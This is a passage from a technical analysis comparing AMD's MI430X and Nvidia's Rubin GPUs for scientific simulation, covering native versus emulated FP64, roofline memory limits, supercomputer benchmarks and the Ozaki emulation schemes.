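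The usual reply is that surrogates depend on simulations. AIFS learned from reconstructions of past weather that ECMWF had made by combining observations with its physics-based model. It also starts each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that the physics-based system helps to produce, and ECMWF still runs both models. In the materials project, Merchant and colleagues trained the neural networks on the results of their quantum-mechanical calculations over six rounds, and the share of suggested structures that proved stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%. Without the calculations, the networks would have had no training data, and the researchers could not have known which suggestions were wrong.

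Surrogates are also least reliable for candidates that differ greatly from their training data. Since the purpose of using agents is to find unusual candidates, a careful team will want to simulate the most promising ones properly before paying for a prototype.

This reply shows that simulations will remain necessary, but not that their number will rise. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer runs 10,000 simulations of wing shapes to train a surrogate. An agent uses the surrogate to rate a million shapes, and engineers then simulate the best 1,000. The company has run 11,000 simulations, about 99% fewer than if it had simulated every shape. But if its engineers used to simulate 500 shapes a year, it now runs 22 times as many as before. In the second year, it may be able to reuse the surrogate and run only the 1,000 checks, which is twice the old number.

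Whether demand for simulation grows therefore depends on whether agents add candidates faster than surrogates reduce the number of simulations each candidate needs. It also depends on how often a surrogate can be reused. ECMWF forecasts the same atmosphere every day, so it can use one trained surrogate for thousands of forecasts. A company that moves from wings to engine parts to landing gear may need new training simulations each time. Nvidia's prediction is therefore more plausible for varied research and design work than for fields that solve the same problem repeatedly.

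The balance between surrogates and simulations also affects which chips Nvidia would sell. Surrogates are neural networks, so they run well on the low-precision tensor cores that take up much of the standard Rubin. If surrogates take over most of the testing, agents could bring Nvidia a lot of business but only a small market for Rubin HPC.

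## AMD's case: simulation needs native double precision

AMD argues that scientists need fast native FP64 because they must be able to trust their results. It expects AI to increase this need because many future AI models will learn from simulations and repeat the simulations' errors. AMD therefore treats surrogate models as a reason to simulate more accurately, while Nvidia has to explain why they will not replace simulations.

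### Trust in the results

In a May post, AMD (2026) reduced the concerns of scientific customers to one question: "can tomorrow's infrastructure still be trusted to produce correct answers at scale?" People often run a simulation because they cannot easily check the answer any other way. A climate scientist cannot wait until 2080 to check a projection, and an engineer wants to avoid building the prototype. A result spoiled by rounding error may also look reasonable, like the water tank that ends up at 29.54 degrees instead of 30.

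Native FP64 gives every operation about 16 digits of precision, from large matrix multiplications to single lines in old subroutines, without any special effort from the programmer. With lower precision, programmers must first work out where it is safe, and they may have to check again when the program or its inputs change. For a large program that a laboratory has tested over decades, that work could easily outweigh the savings from a faster chip. AMD sees similar problems with emulation, which it says suits fewer than 10% of HPC workloads, as Kampman reports in *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (2026).

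AMD's managers have made the same point repeatedly. *AMD 重申 FP64 不退位，混合精準度成 HPC 未來核心策略* (TechNews, 2026) reports that Joseph George, who runs the company's AI and supercomputing business, ruled out abandoning FP64 in the near term because some important fields cannot compromise on precision. *Researchers 'recognize that AI will never replace HPC,' says AMD executive* (Roach, 2026) quotes an AMD executive at SC26 as saying that high-precision workloads would "exist for a very long time". That is a forecast about customers, while George's statement about AMD's own products covers only the near term, and laboratories keep their programs for decades.

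With native FP64, rounding is rarely the problem, so scientists who get a strange result can usually look for the cause elsewhere. FP64 still rounds, though, so calculations that are very sensitive to small errors can fail. Extra digits also can't correct flawed physics in a model. For example, a climate model with grid cells 10 kilometres wide will miss individual clouds at any precision.

### Errors that AI models inherit

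AMD's second argument concerns training data. It expects many AI models for climate science, materials, nuclear engineering and fluid dynamics to learn from simulations. In the same post, AMD warned that models trained on "low-precision or numerically unstable data inherit those limitations".

This is plausible when the errors are all in the same direction. If a developer trains a surrogate on FP32 simulations of that water tank, it will predict that the tank warms by 9.54 degrees instead of 10. Random errors would largely cancel out, but adding more FP32 simulations will not fix this one because they all contain it. Developers usually test a surrogate on simulations kept out of the training set, and if those also ran in FP32, the surrogate would pass the test despite the error.

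The argument is weaker when low precision affects only the last few digits of a simulation's results. If a surrogate misses the simulated result by 1%, nobody will notice an error in the sixth digit of its training data. Training data from a careful FP32 simulation could then be as useful as FP64 data. AMD's post cites no experiment that compares surrogates trained on FP64 and FP32 simulations of the same system. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run and would show which fields need FP64 training data.

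### Separate chips for AI and simulation

AMD split its chip range a year before Nvidia announced Rubin HPC. In November 2025, AMD (2025) told investors that its MI400 family would include the MI455X for AI and the MI430X for both HPC and "sovereign AI", which is AI that a country runs on infrastructure it controls, usually with government backing.

When it launched the family in July 2026, AMD (2026) said that AI infrastructure was becoming more specialized. The largest AI data centres train and run frontier models, while national and scientific computing centres also want numerical accuracy, security and long-term control of their systems. Chen's *AMD splits next-generation data center GPUs for specialized AI demand* (2026) likewise described the range as products for different users. AMD has since added a third chip, the MI450X, for AI. It has the same computing power as the MI455X but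 only 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026).

According to heise's *Back to basics*, AMD has to produce compute dies for the MI430X that are separate from the MI455X's, with arithmetic units and data paths for 64-bit values. The MI455X's units are mainly for formats of 4 to 16 bits. Much of the rest looks the same, as both GPUs have 256 workgroup processors (blocks of arithmetic units, roughly comparable to Nvidia's streaming multiprocessors), 432 gigabytes of HBM4 and 23.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

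This similarity may explain how AMD can afford a chip for a fairly small market. In a white paper on the MI455X, AMD describes eight small compute dies, with the main cache on two other dies. If the MI430X is built the same way, AMD could replace the compute dies and keep much of the rest of the design.

### What the MI430X gains and gives up

AMD expects the MI430X to be available in 2027. In its July announcement, AMD gave only one performance figure for the chip, its FP64 speed. The table compares AMD's listed peak specifications for the MI430X with those of its predecessor, the MI355X, and the standard Rubin.

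| | MI355X | MI430X | Standard Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native FP64 | 78.6 TFLOPS | 288 TFLOPS | 33 TFLOPS |
| FP4 (dense for Rubin) | About 10 PFLOPS | 9.2 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |

(One PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS. The MI355X's FP4 speed follows from AMD's statement that the MI455X, at 40 PFLOPS, is four times as fast.)

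The MI355X was a hybrid for AI and scientific computing, and each of its successors improves on it for only one of those uses. Compared with the MI355X, the MI430X is 3.7 times as fast at FP64 but slightly slower at FP4, while the MI455X is four times as fast at FP4. A laboratory that chooses the MI430X therefore gets less than a quarter of the MI455X's FP4 speed for AI work.

Although the MI430X is a specialized chip, it works as a general-purpose one for customers who do a lot of both simulation and AI. Its FP4 speed is 32 times its FP64 speed. The equivalent ratio, using the lowest-precision format each chip supports, was 30 for Nvidia's H100 in 2022 and is more than 1,000 for the standard Rubin, so AMD has roughly restored the balance that Nvidia's flagship had four years ago. AMD also markets the MI430X as a single platform on which research institutions can combine simulation and AI,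 much as Nvidia once marketed the A100.

AMD's memory figures have changed during development. In May, heise still gave the MI430X's bandwidth as 19.6 terabytes per second, 16% below the current specification. (An AMD page on the whole family gives 2.3 terabytes per second in one place, evidently a misprint for 23.3.)

### Four GPUs without a switch

AMD's proposed node has one EPYC CPU and four MI430X GPUs, as Peddie explains in *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (2026). Infinity Fabric, AMD's counterpart to NVLink, connects each GPU directly to the other three. The node therefore doesn't need a switch, a separate chip that forwards data between GPUs, so it has fewer parts to power and cool.

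Connecting every GPU directly to every other is practical only in small groups. Four GPUs need six links, but 72 would need 2,556. The biggest AI models do not fit on a few GPUs, so AMD puts 72 MI455Xs in a rack called Helios and connects them through switches.

The MI430X also has slower links. AMD specifies up to 384 gigabytes per second in each direction for each GPU, or 128 to each neighbour if the GPU divides its bandwidth evenly. The MI455X has 1.8 terabytes per second in each direction, nearly five times as much. (AMD advertises this as 3.6 because it counts both directions.)

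Many simulations can tolerate slower links because GPUs exchange only the values along their shared borders. Suppose each GPU handles a cube 1,000 cells on each side, with one FP64 value per cell. The cube takes up 8 gigabytes, but one face only 8 megabytes. At peak speeds, the GPU needs about 0.34 milliseconds to read the whole cube from its own memory and about 0.06 milliseconds to send a face to its neighbour. The MI430X would be less suited to programs that exchange much more data, such as those in which every region affects every other.

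The direct links also end at the edge of the node, so a simulation on thousands of GPUs has to use the supercomputer's general network for most of its connections. The larger memory can help there. With 50% more memory than the standard Rubin, each GPU can hold a cube with 50% more cells. A cube's surface grows more slowly than its volume, so the GPU exchanges about 13% less border data per cell.

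The MI430X has a separate CPU, unlike AMD's MI300A, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one package. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, uses the MI300A. AMD says developers who have worked with the MI300A can carry over their experience and the idea of shared memory, but they may have to pay more attention to where their data is stored.

### From six times Rubin to 8.7 times

In May 2026, AMD projected "more than 200 TFLOPs" of native FP64 for the MI430X, and more than six times the FP64 performance of Nvidia's Rubin. In July it raised those projections to 288 TFLOPS and 8.7 times. Both ratios are consistent with 33 TFLOPS for the standard Rubin (200 ÷ 33 is 6.1, and 288 ÷ 33 is 8.7), so the increase came from AMD's higher figure for the MI430X. AMD may not have improved the chip in those two months, since the May figure was only a minimum.

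AMD's engineers projected these theoretical peak speeds, and nobody has measured them on a finished product. AMD warns in its footnotes that the results may change when the chips are on sale.

AMD's comparison covers only vector FP64. That is reasonable, since any simulation code can use it, but it leaves out the 200 TFLOPS that the standard Rubin can reach in matrix multiplication with emulation. For a laboratory that accepts emulated results in its matrix calculations, the MI430X, at 288 TFLOPS, would be only 1.4 times as fast, a much smaller advantage than AMD advertises.

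Above all, AMD's comparison is with the standard Rubin, not Rubin HPC. AMD published the 8.7 figure four months before Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, and AMD cannot calculate a new ratio until Nvidia discloses the chip's FP64 speed. If Nvidia raised native FP64 only in proportion to the number of CUDA cores, Rubin HPC would reach about 58 TFLOPS and the MI430X would still be five times as fast. But Nvidia could add many more FP64 units, or hardly any, so the real ratio may be very different.

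### Projected gains over the MI300A

AMD has also compared the MI430X with its own MI300A. Peddie reports projected gains of between 3.96 and 5.57 times on four benchmarks:

- HPL, which tests dense FP64 arithmetic;
- BabelStream, which tests memory bandwidth by reading and writing long arrays;
- a mixed-precision benchmark; and
- a benchmark that depends heavily on communication.

AMD measured the MI300A's results but estimated the MI430X's from engineering models and preliminary silicon targets. These projections are still more informative than peak speeds because they include AMD's estimate of how much of the peak a program can use.

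Peddie calculates that the HPL projection of roughly 190 TFLOPS is about 66% of the MI430X's peak. That would be more than three times the 55 to 59 TFLOPS per GPU that Lockwood finds for systems with H100-generation GPUs, but those systems achieve more than 80% of the H100's peak matrix speed. AMD may be cautious in projecting only two thirds of peak, or the chip may be unable to sustain its full FP64 speed within its power limit.

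The difference affects how many GPUs a supercomputer needs. An exascale machine performs at least a million TFLOPS. That would take about 3,500 MI430X GPUs at peak speed, but about 5,300 at the projected HPL speed, before allowing for losses when so many GPUs work together.

On BabelStream, a memory-bound benchmark, AMD projects about 86% of peak bandwidth, or roughly 20 terabytes per second. The standard Rubin would reach about 19 if it achieved the same share of its own peak. AMD's lead would then be about 6%, even though its peak arithmetic rate is 8.7 times as high.

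## Is simulation limited by arithmetic or by data movement?

AMD has a large lead in peak arithmetic and a small lead in bandwidth. Which lead matters more to a laboratory depends on how much arithmetic its programs do with each byte they fetch from memory.

### The roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of floating-point operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory. Multiplying it by the memory bandwidth gives the highest speed that the memory can sustain. The chip cannot exceed its peak arithmetic speed either, so the attainable speed is the lesser of the two:

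attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this the roofline model because of its shape on a graph. As intensity rises, attainable speed climbs in a straight line and then goes flat at the chip's peak. The corner, called the ridge point, is at the intensity equal to peak speed divided by bandwidth. A program to the left of it is memory-limited and gains nothing from extra arithmetic units, while one to the right is arithmetic-limited and gains nothing from faster memory.

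| GPU | Native FP64 (TFLOPS) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 1.25 | 8 | 0.16 |
| MI455X | 5 | 23.3 | 0.21 |
| Standard Rubin | 33 | 22 | 1.5 |
| MI355X | 78.6 | 8 | 9.8 |
| MI430X | 288 | 23.3 | 12.4 |

The standard Rubin and the MI430X have nearly the same memory bandwidth. Rubin's ridge point is lower only because its peak FP64 rate is lower, so although fewer programs are memory-limited on Rubin, this is not an advantage.

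### Sparse matrices, stencils and dense matrices

Many engineering programs spend much of their time multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector (a list of numbers). For each non-zero entry in the matrix, the GPU reads an eight-byte value and a four-byte position, then does one multiplication and one addition. This works out to 2 operations per 12 bytes, or 0.167 per byte. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the standard Rubin to 3.7 TFLOPS and the MI430X to 3.9, which reduces AMD's lead from 8.7-fold to 6%.

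Suppose the earlier model of a bridge has 100 million points instead of one million, so its matrix takes up 32.4 gigabytes. The standard Rubin needs 1.47 milliseconds to read the matrix and 0.16 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, which it can do while it reads. The MI430X needs 1.39 milliseconds to read the matrix and 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Its faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the total time, because reading the matrix takes longer than the arithmetic on both chips.

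(The 6% assumes 22 terabytes per second for Rubin. With the 19.2 that Nvidia lists for GPUs in its large AI installations, AMD's lead would be 21%.)

To run faster on the same memory, a program has to move fewer bytes. Adams (2026), in *A Natively Blocked, Device-Resident Algebraic Multigrid GPU Path in PETSc*, tested this on a program that calculates how solids deform. Each point in the model can move in three directions, so the matrix's non-zero entries come in three-by-three blocks, and the nine values in a block can share one stored position. Each block then takes 76 bytes instead of 108, which should make multiplying by the matrix up to 1.42 times as fast. Adams measured that 1.42-fold speed-up on 27 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. On a single GPU, however, the new format was slower than Nvidia's well-tuned routine for the ordinary format.

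A stencil does somewhat more arithmetic per byte. A simple three-dimensional one reads a cell and its six neighbours and performs about eight operations. If the GPU keeps the neighbours in its cache (a small, fast memory on the chip), it reads each value from HBM once and writes one result, a total of 16 bytes per cell. The intensity is then 0.5 operations per byte, which allows 11 TFLOPS on the standard Rubin and 11.7 on the MI430X. Without any reuse, the GPU would have to move 64 bytes per cell, and both speeds would fall by three quarters.

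Even this modest amount of arithmetic is too much for the B300. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026) calculates that the chip's memory could sustain 4 TFLOPS on such a stencil, but its FP64 units can deliver only 1.3. Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, agrees with AMD about the problem but not the remedy, arguing that software can take over most of the work of FP64 hardware.

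Dense matrix multiplication is at the other extreme. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes 1.1 trillion operations, but the inputs and result occupy only 1.6 gigabytes, so the intensity is about 683 operations per byte. Moving the data takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on either chip. The arithmetic takes 33 milliseconds on the standard Rubin's native units and 3.8 on the MI430X, so AMD's chip keeps its full lead in arithmetic speed.

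| Calculation | Operations per byte | Standard Rubin (TFLOPS) | MI430X (TFLOPS) | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix × vector | 0.167 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 1.06× |
| Seven-point stencil | 0.5 | 11 | 11.7 | 1.06× |
| Illustrative program | 5 | 33 | 117 | 3.5× |
| Dense matrix × matrix | 683 | 33 | 288 | 8.7× |

The illustrative program falls between the two chips' ridge points, 1.5 and 12.4 operations per byte. In this range, native arithmetic limits the standard Rubin, while memory limits the MI430X. The MI430X is still faster, and its lead grows with intensity, from 2.1 times Rubin's speed at three operations per byte to about seven times at ten.

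### Scattered data

All of these speeds are ceilings, and scattered data can keep a program far below them.

In the sparse multiplication, the matrix entries are stored in order in memory, but the vector values they multiply may be scattered. A GPU issues memory requests for 32 threads (parallel strands of a program) at a time. If the threads read neighbouring FP64 numbers, the GPU needs only eight 32-byte blocks. If the numbers are scattered, it may need 32 blocks and use only a quarter of each. Arranging the data carefully can avoid this. *GPUSparse* (2026), which describes a text-search program that does this, reports 3.77 blocks per request, against a maximum of 32.

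In the worst case, each non-zero entry requires reading 12 bytes for the matrix and 32 for the vector value, 44 in total. The standard Rubin would then reach only 1.0 TFLOPS and the MI430X 1.1. If new hardware could fetch just the eight useful bytes of the vector, the total would fall to 20 bytes and the program would run 2.2 times as fast with the same memory. That gain is much larger than AMD's 6% advantage in bandwidth, so if sparse data acceleration does something like this, it could determine which company's chip is faster for this kind of work.

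Most programs do better than the worst case because nearby rows of a matrix often need the same vector values, which the cache may still hold. How often the cache still holds them depends on the problem. *Accelerating Distributed Digital Ising Machines* (2026), a paper on specialised machines for optimisation problems, includes measurements on an Nvidia RTX 4070, a consumer GPU. Its first-level cache supplied about 40% of requests for a network laid out as a regular grid, but only 13% for one whose connected points lay further apart.

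Memory delay also matters, but the roofline model leaves it out. If the memory takes 600 nanoseconds to answer a request, the standard Rubin must always have 13.2 megabytes in transit to use its full 22 terabytes per second. That is about 1,840 blocks of 32 bytes for each of its 224 multiprocessors. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs can hold 2,048 threads per multiprocessor, so nearly every thread would need a request in progress at all times. Threads that must first look up where their data is stored cannot issue requests that steadily, so a program may run slowly even though the memory is partly idle.

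Chip designers have several general remedies:

- larger caches, which keep more values on the chip;
- prefetching, in which hardware requests data before the program needs it;
- gather units, which collect scattered values and pass them on in order; and
- small processors beside the memory, which work on the data where they are.

The Ising machine uses the last of these. Programmers can also speed up their code considerably on existing GPUs. On the RTX 4070, arranging data so that threads read consecutive addresses made the program up to 1.6 times as fast once bandwidth was the limit. For large problems, setting the cache not to keep data that the program would not reuse made it 1.44 times as fast.

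Nvidia has not described its remedy for the data-movement bottleneck. The choice matters to programmers because a larger cache helps existing code automatically, while a gather unit may require new instructions.

### Two benchmarks on the largest supercomputers

Supercomputer operators publish results for two benchmarks at nearly opposite ends of the roofline. HPL solves a dense system of equations and is mostly matrix multiplication. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) solves a sparse system step by step, using many sparse multiplications and reductions. Its designers wanted a test that behaves more like many simulations.

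TOP500 (2026) publishes HPL speeds and theoretical peaks, and TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) publishes HPCG speeds. Dividing each system's June 2026 scores by its peak gives the following:

| System | Main processors | HPL, share of peak | HPCG, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | CPUs only | 80% | 0.80% |
| El Capitan (US) | AMD MI300A | 64% | 0.62% |
| Frontier (US) | AMD MI250X | 66% | 0.68% |
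| Aurora (US) | Intel GPU Max | 51% | 0.28% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | CPUs only | 82% | 3.0% |
| Alps (Switzerland) | Nvidia GH200 | 76% | 0.64% |

(TOP500 calculates peaks from advertised clock rates, so the percentages are approximate. The top five systems kept their places in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Ma (2026), in *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, gives unchanged scores for LineShine and El Capitan.)

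El Capitan runs HPL about 100 times as fast as HPCG. Fugaku, which dates from 2020, has 19% of El Capitan's peak speed but 92% of its HPCG score, because its processors combine fast memory with fairly modest arithmetic speed. A laboratory that ran only programs like HPCG would have gained very little from El Capitan's extra arithmetic speed.

SoftBank's CHIE-4 and Alps are a closer comparison because both use Nvidia GPUs. CHIE-4, which uses B200s, has less than a third of Alps' HPL speed but scores slightly higher on HPCG. The B200 has roughly twice the memory bandwidth of the GPU in Alps and a little over half its matrix FP64 speed. If bandwidth limits HPCG and arithmetic limits HPL, the HPCG-to-HPL ratio should be about 3.6 times as high on CHIE-4 as on Alps. It is 3.3 times as high, which is close for such a simple estimate.

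The network, as well as memory, keeps HPCG scores low, because the benchmark's reductions need a contribution from every processor in the machine. Most real simulation programs fall somewhere between HPCG, which does very little arithmetic per byte, and HPL, which does an unusual amount.

### What limits real programs

The largest recent survey covers Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) examined 75,703 jobs that scientists ran on its A100 GPUs in March 2025. The system recorded how busy each GPU's arithmetic units and memory were every ten seconds. The researchers used these readings to estimate each job's arithmetic intensity, compared it with the A100's ridge point, and classified 81% of the jobs as memory-limited.

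This is good evidence for Nvidia's premise, but it has two weaknesses. The label means only that a job did little arithmetic per byte, so some of these jobs may have been waiting for a CPU, the network or a slow response from memory, and more bandwidth would not have helped. The figure also counts jobs rather than computing time. About 85% of the jobs used a single node with four GPUs, while the few large jobs took up a disproportionate share of the machine.

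More importantly, the 81% applies to the A100. The version in most of Perlmutter's GPU nodes has a ridge point of about 6 operations per byte in vector FP64. A program that does three operations per byte is memory-limited on that chip but would be arithmetic-limited on the standard Rubin. Buyers therefore cannot assume that programs that are memory-limited on the A100 will be unaffected by a chip with less arithmetic throughput relative to its bandwidth.

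Researchers at AMD have tried to estimate how many programs would be affected. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) measured 131 kernels (the individual routines that run on a GPU) on AMD's MI350X and MI355X. The kernels came from 11 applications and benchmarks, with the applications covering fields such as molecular dynamics, fluid flow and reactor physics. Most of the workloads were memory-limited on those chips, as Nvidia would expect, but about 50 of the kernels, or 38%, would become arithmetic-limited on the standard Rubin. On AMD's own AI chip, the MI455X, roughly 100 would be arithmetic-limited.

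AMD's researchers chose the programs, and many of them are small stand-ins for larger codes. They also counted every kernel equally, whether it runs for a second or a week. The result is still useful because it is inconvenient for both companies. AMD's data support the view that bandwidth limits most simulation on today's HPC chips, but they also suggest that Nvidia has cut FP64 on the standard Rubin far enough to affect a large minority of kernels.

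The estimate assumes that a kernel has the same intensity on Rubin as on AMD's chips, which is doubtful. *Astrophysics on GPUs* (2026) reports that the AGILE code does 4.4 times as many operations per byte on Nvidia's A100 as on AMD's MI250X. The likely reason is the A100's cache, which is five times as large as the one available to each half of the MI250X, so the A100 fetches less data from memory for the same calculation. The MI250X has about four times the peak FP64 speed, but AGILE gains nothing from it because the two GPUs have similar bandwidth. A difference in cache between Rubin HPC and the MI430X could easily outweigh a 6% difference in bandwidth.

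The limit can shift from one chip to another. *foap4* (2026), which describes a framework for simulating fluids, estimates that its gas-flow program uses about half of the available memory bandwidth on the H100 and A100, but only 15 to 30% on the GTX 1080 Ti. That older gaming card runs FP64 at 1/32 of its FP32 speed, compared with half on the other two. Its slow FP64 arithmetic probably kept the program from using more of the bandwidth, much as Matsuoka calculates for the B300.

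The second code, GMGPolar, solves equations for fusion plasmas. It is sparse but "matrix-free", meaning it recalculates matrix entries as needed instead of reading them from memory. *Memory- and compute-optimized geometric multigrid GMGPolar for curvilinear coordinate representations* (2025) finds that GMGPolar is not memory-limited on an Intel CPU node with a ridge point of about 4.6. In theory, a program with an arithmetic intensity equal to that ridge point would run 3.3 times as fast on the MI430X as on the standard Rubin. Programmers limited by slow memory can thus replace data movement with arithmetic, which makes AMD's chip more attractive.

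Sparse problems therefore differ in whether they need fast arithmetic or fast data movement. Nvidia's *HPC / Scientific Computing* page, introducing a new version of the company's direct solver library, describes sparse linear systems as central to nearly every engineering and scientific simulation. Direct solvers break a matrix into factors, and in large three-dimensional problems much of that work is on dense blocks, where arithmetic speed matters.

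Some of the routines on Nvidia's list hardly use floating-point arithmetic. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026) examines data processing on GPUs, such as database queries, and finds that fewer than 1% of the instructions are floating-point operations. As memory gets faster, the limit becomes the rate at which the GPU can execute instructions, including comparisons and address calculations. CUDA cores handle most of these instructions. Sorting and data analysis could therefore benefit from Rubin HPC's 50,000 cores even if its FP64 speed turns out to be low, and AMD's FP64 advantage would not matter for them.

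### Which programs favour which company

Nvidia's argument applies to iterative sparse solvers, simple stencils, sorting and reductions, while AMD's applies to dense quantum-chemistry calculations, matrix-free solvers and any other code that does more than a few operations per byte of data moved.

Many programs contain both kinds of work. Suppose a simulation on the standard Rubin spends 80% of its time on sparse multiplications and 20% on dense ones in native FP64. On the MI430X, the sparse part would run 1.06 times as fast and the dense part 8.7 times as fast, but the whole program would run only about 1.3 times as fast. If the time were split evenly, the program would run 1.9 times as fast. A laboratory needs to know how much time its own programs spend on each kind of work before it can make much use of AMD's headline figure.

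Rubin HPC cannot be plotted on the same graph yet because Nvidia has not disclosed its FP64 speed or bandwidth. If both grew in proportion to the number of CUDA cores, they would reach about 58 TFLOPS and 38 terabytes per second, and the ridge point would stay at 1.5 operations per byte. Rubin HPC would then be about 65% faster than the MI430X on sparse multiplications and simple stencils, while the MI430X would be faster on programs with more than about 2.5 operations per byte. If bandwidth stayed at 22 terabytes per second instead, Nvidia's case for the chip would depend almost entirely on how much waste its sparse data acceleration can remove.

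## Can emulated double precision replace the native kind?

AMD's 8.7-fold lead in dense matrix multiplication is for chips using their native FP64 units. Nvidia's software can instead emulate FP64 matrix multiplication on the tensor cores, which raises the standard Rubin's listed speed from 33 TFLOPS to 200. AMD replies that few programs can use this method and that it uses too much memory.

### Cutting numbers into slices

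Most emulation of this kind uses the Ozaki scheme, which Ozaki and three colleagues published in 2012. It works like long multiplication on paper, but splits numbers into pieces of several digits rather than single digits.

Suppose a machine can only multiply two-digit numbers and has to calculate 1,234 × 5,678. It can cut the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78, and then multiply the pieces:

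- 12 × 56 = 672 ten-thousands, or 6,720,000
- 12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840 hundreds, or 284,000
- 34 × 78 = 2,652

The sum is 7,006,652, which is exactly right. A GPU does the same with whole matrices:

1. The software scales each row of the first matrix and each column of the second by a power of two, so that every value in them lies between -1 and 1. All the values in a row or column now share one exponent.
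2. It cuts each value into 8-bit integers. The first slices of all the values form one matrix, the second slices another, and so on.
3. The tensor cores multiply the slices of one matrix by the slices of the other. These products are exact, because the tensor cores add them up in 32-bit integers, which have room for all the digits.
4. The software adds the partial results with their proper weights, undoes the scaling and converts the total to FP64.

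The method's weakness is the number of multiplications. Splitting each number into two slices requires four products, and splitting it into *s* slices requires *s* × *s*. The software can skip the products with the smallest weights, since they hardly affect the result. Leaving out 34 × 78 in the example changes the answer by 0.04%. Skipping these products saves almost half the work, but the total still grows roughly with the square of the number of slices.

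| Slices | Bits kept per number | All products | Without the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 31 | 16 | 10 |
| 7 | 55 | 49 | 28 |
| 8 | 63 | 64 | 36 |
| 10 | 79 | 100 | 55 |

An FP64 significand has 53 bits, so it needs seven slices and at least 28 products. Emulation is therefore faster only if the tensor cores are more than 28 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as the chip is at native FP64. On Nvidia's B200, they are about 112 times as fast. Emulation's advantage grows as chips are designed more for AI and less for FP64.

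### Remainders instead of slices

In *Ozaki Scheme II* (2025), Ozaki and colleagues reduced the number of multiplications by replacing the slices with remainders. Takahashi and Ishibashi had proposed using remainders for exact calculation in 1960.

To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, this method divides both numbers by 199, 200 and 201 and keeps only the remainders. It then multiplies each pair of remainders and divides the product by the same divisor, again keeping only the remainder.

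| Divisor | Remainder of 1,234 | Remainder of 5,678 | Product | Remainder of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 40 | 106 | 4,240 | 61 |
| 200 | 34 | 78 | 2,652 | 52 |
| 201 | 28 | 50 | 1,400 | 194 |

The only whole number below 7,999,800 that leaves remainders of 61, 52 and 194 when divided by 199, 200 and 201 is 7,006,652, so three small multiplications give the same answer as four. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that there is only one such number, provided that no two divisors share a factor and the answer is smaller than the product of the divisors (199 × 200 × 201 = 7,999,800).

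The saving is larger for longer numbers, because the number of divisors grows only in proportion to the length of the result. Multiplying two 53-bit numbers gives up to 106 bits. Adding 4,096 such products, as when multiplying fairly large matrices, takes up to 12 more bits, and the sign takes another. Each divisor fits in eight bits and contributes slightly less than that, so a 119-bit result needs about 16 divisors and 16 multiplications. Świrydowicz and colleagues, the AMD researchers, also say FP64 accuracy needs 15 or 16.

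The tensor cores can still do these multiplications exactly. According to *Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (2026), a 32-bit total can hold the sum of up to 131,072 products, and software can split longer sums into blocks.

### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia added FP64 emulation to cuBLAS, its matrix library, in an update to version 13.0 of its CUDA software. In a talk before the release, Bayraktar (2025), who works on Nvidia's mathematical software, said that users must switch it on and that it then also applies to other libraries that rely on cuBLAS. Users can do this with a single setting, without changing their programs.

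Nvidia probably reaches the 200 TFLOPS it lists for the standard Rubin with a method like that of *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026), which adapts the remainders to FP8. The chip is too slow at 8-bit integer operations to reach that figure with them. It performs only 250 trillion per second, according to the specifications Mujtaba reproduces. Divided among 16 multiplications, that would yield less than 16 TFLOPS, under half the native speed. Rubin is 70 times as fast in FP8, at 17,500 TFLOPS, which is enough for 87 FP8 operations per FP64 operation at the listed speed.

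In June 2026 Nvidia was still promoting Rubin's native FP64 alongside emulation, so its position is that emulation can take over matrix multiplication while native units handle the rest.

### Numbers of very different sizes

Emulation works worst when a row or column mixes very large and very small numbers, because they must all share one scale.

Suppose a row contains 1,000 and 0.001, and it is multiplied by a column containing 0.001 and 1,000. The correct result is 1,000 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2. If the shared format keeps five digits, counted from the largest value, it can store 1,000.0 but rounds 0.001 to zero. Both products are then zero, so the result is 0 instead of 2. Native FP64 avoids this error because every number has its own exponent.

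Świrydowicz and colleagues tested this with 1,024-by-1,024 random matrices. They multiplied the columns of the first matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the second by the same powers. These factors cancel, so the exact product doesn't change, and native FP64 gave the same answer as before. The remainder method lost accuracy even with moderate factors. Once the factors ranged from about 2⁻³⁴ to 2³⁴, the overall size of its result was visibly wrong, although the researchers used 16 divisors.

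The remedy is to keep more digits when the data require it. Nvidia's researchers describe how in a paper on DGEMM, the programmers' name for FP64 matrix multiplication. Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, estimate the extra digits for each row and column as follows:

extra digits = largest exponent in the row + largest exponent in the column − largest exponent among their products

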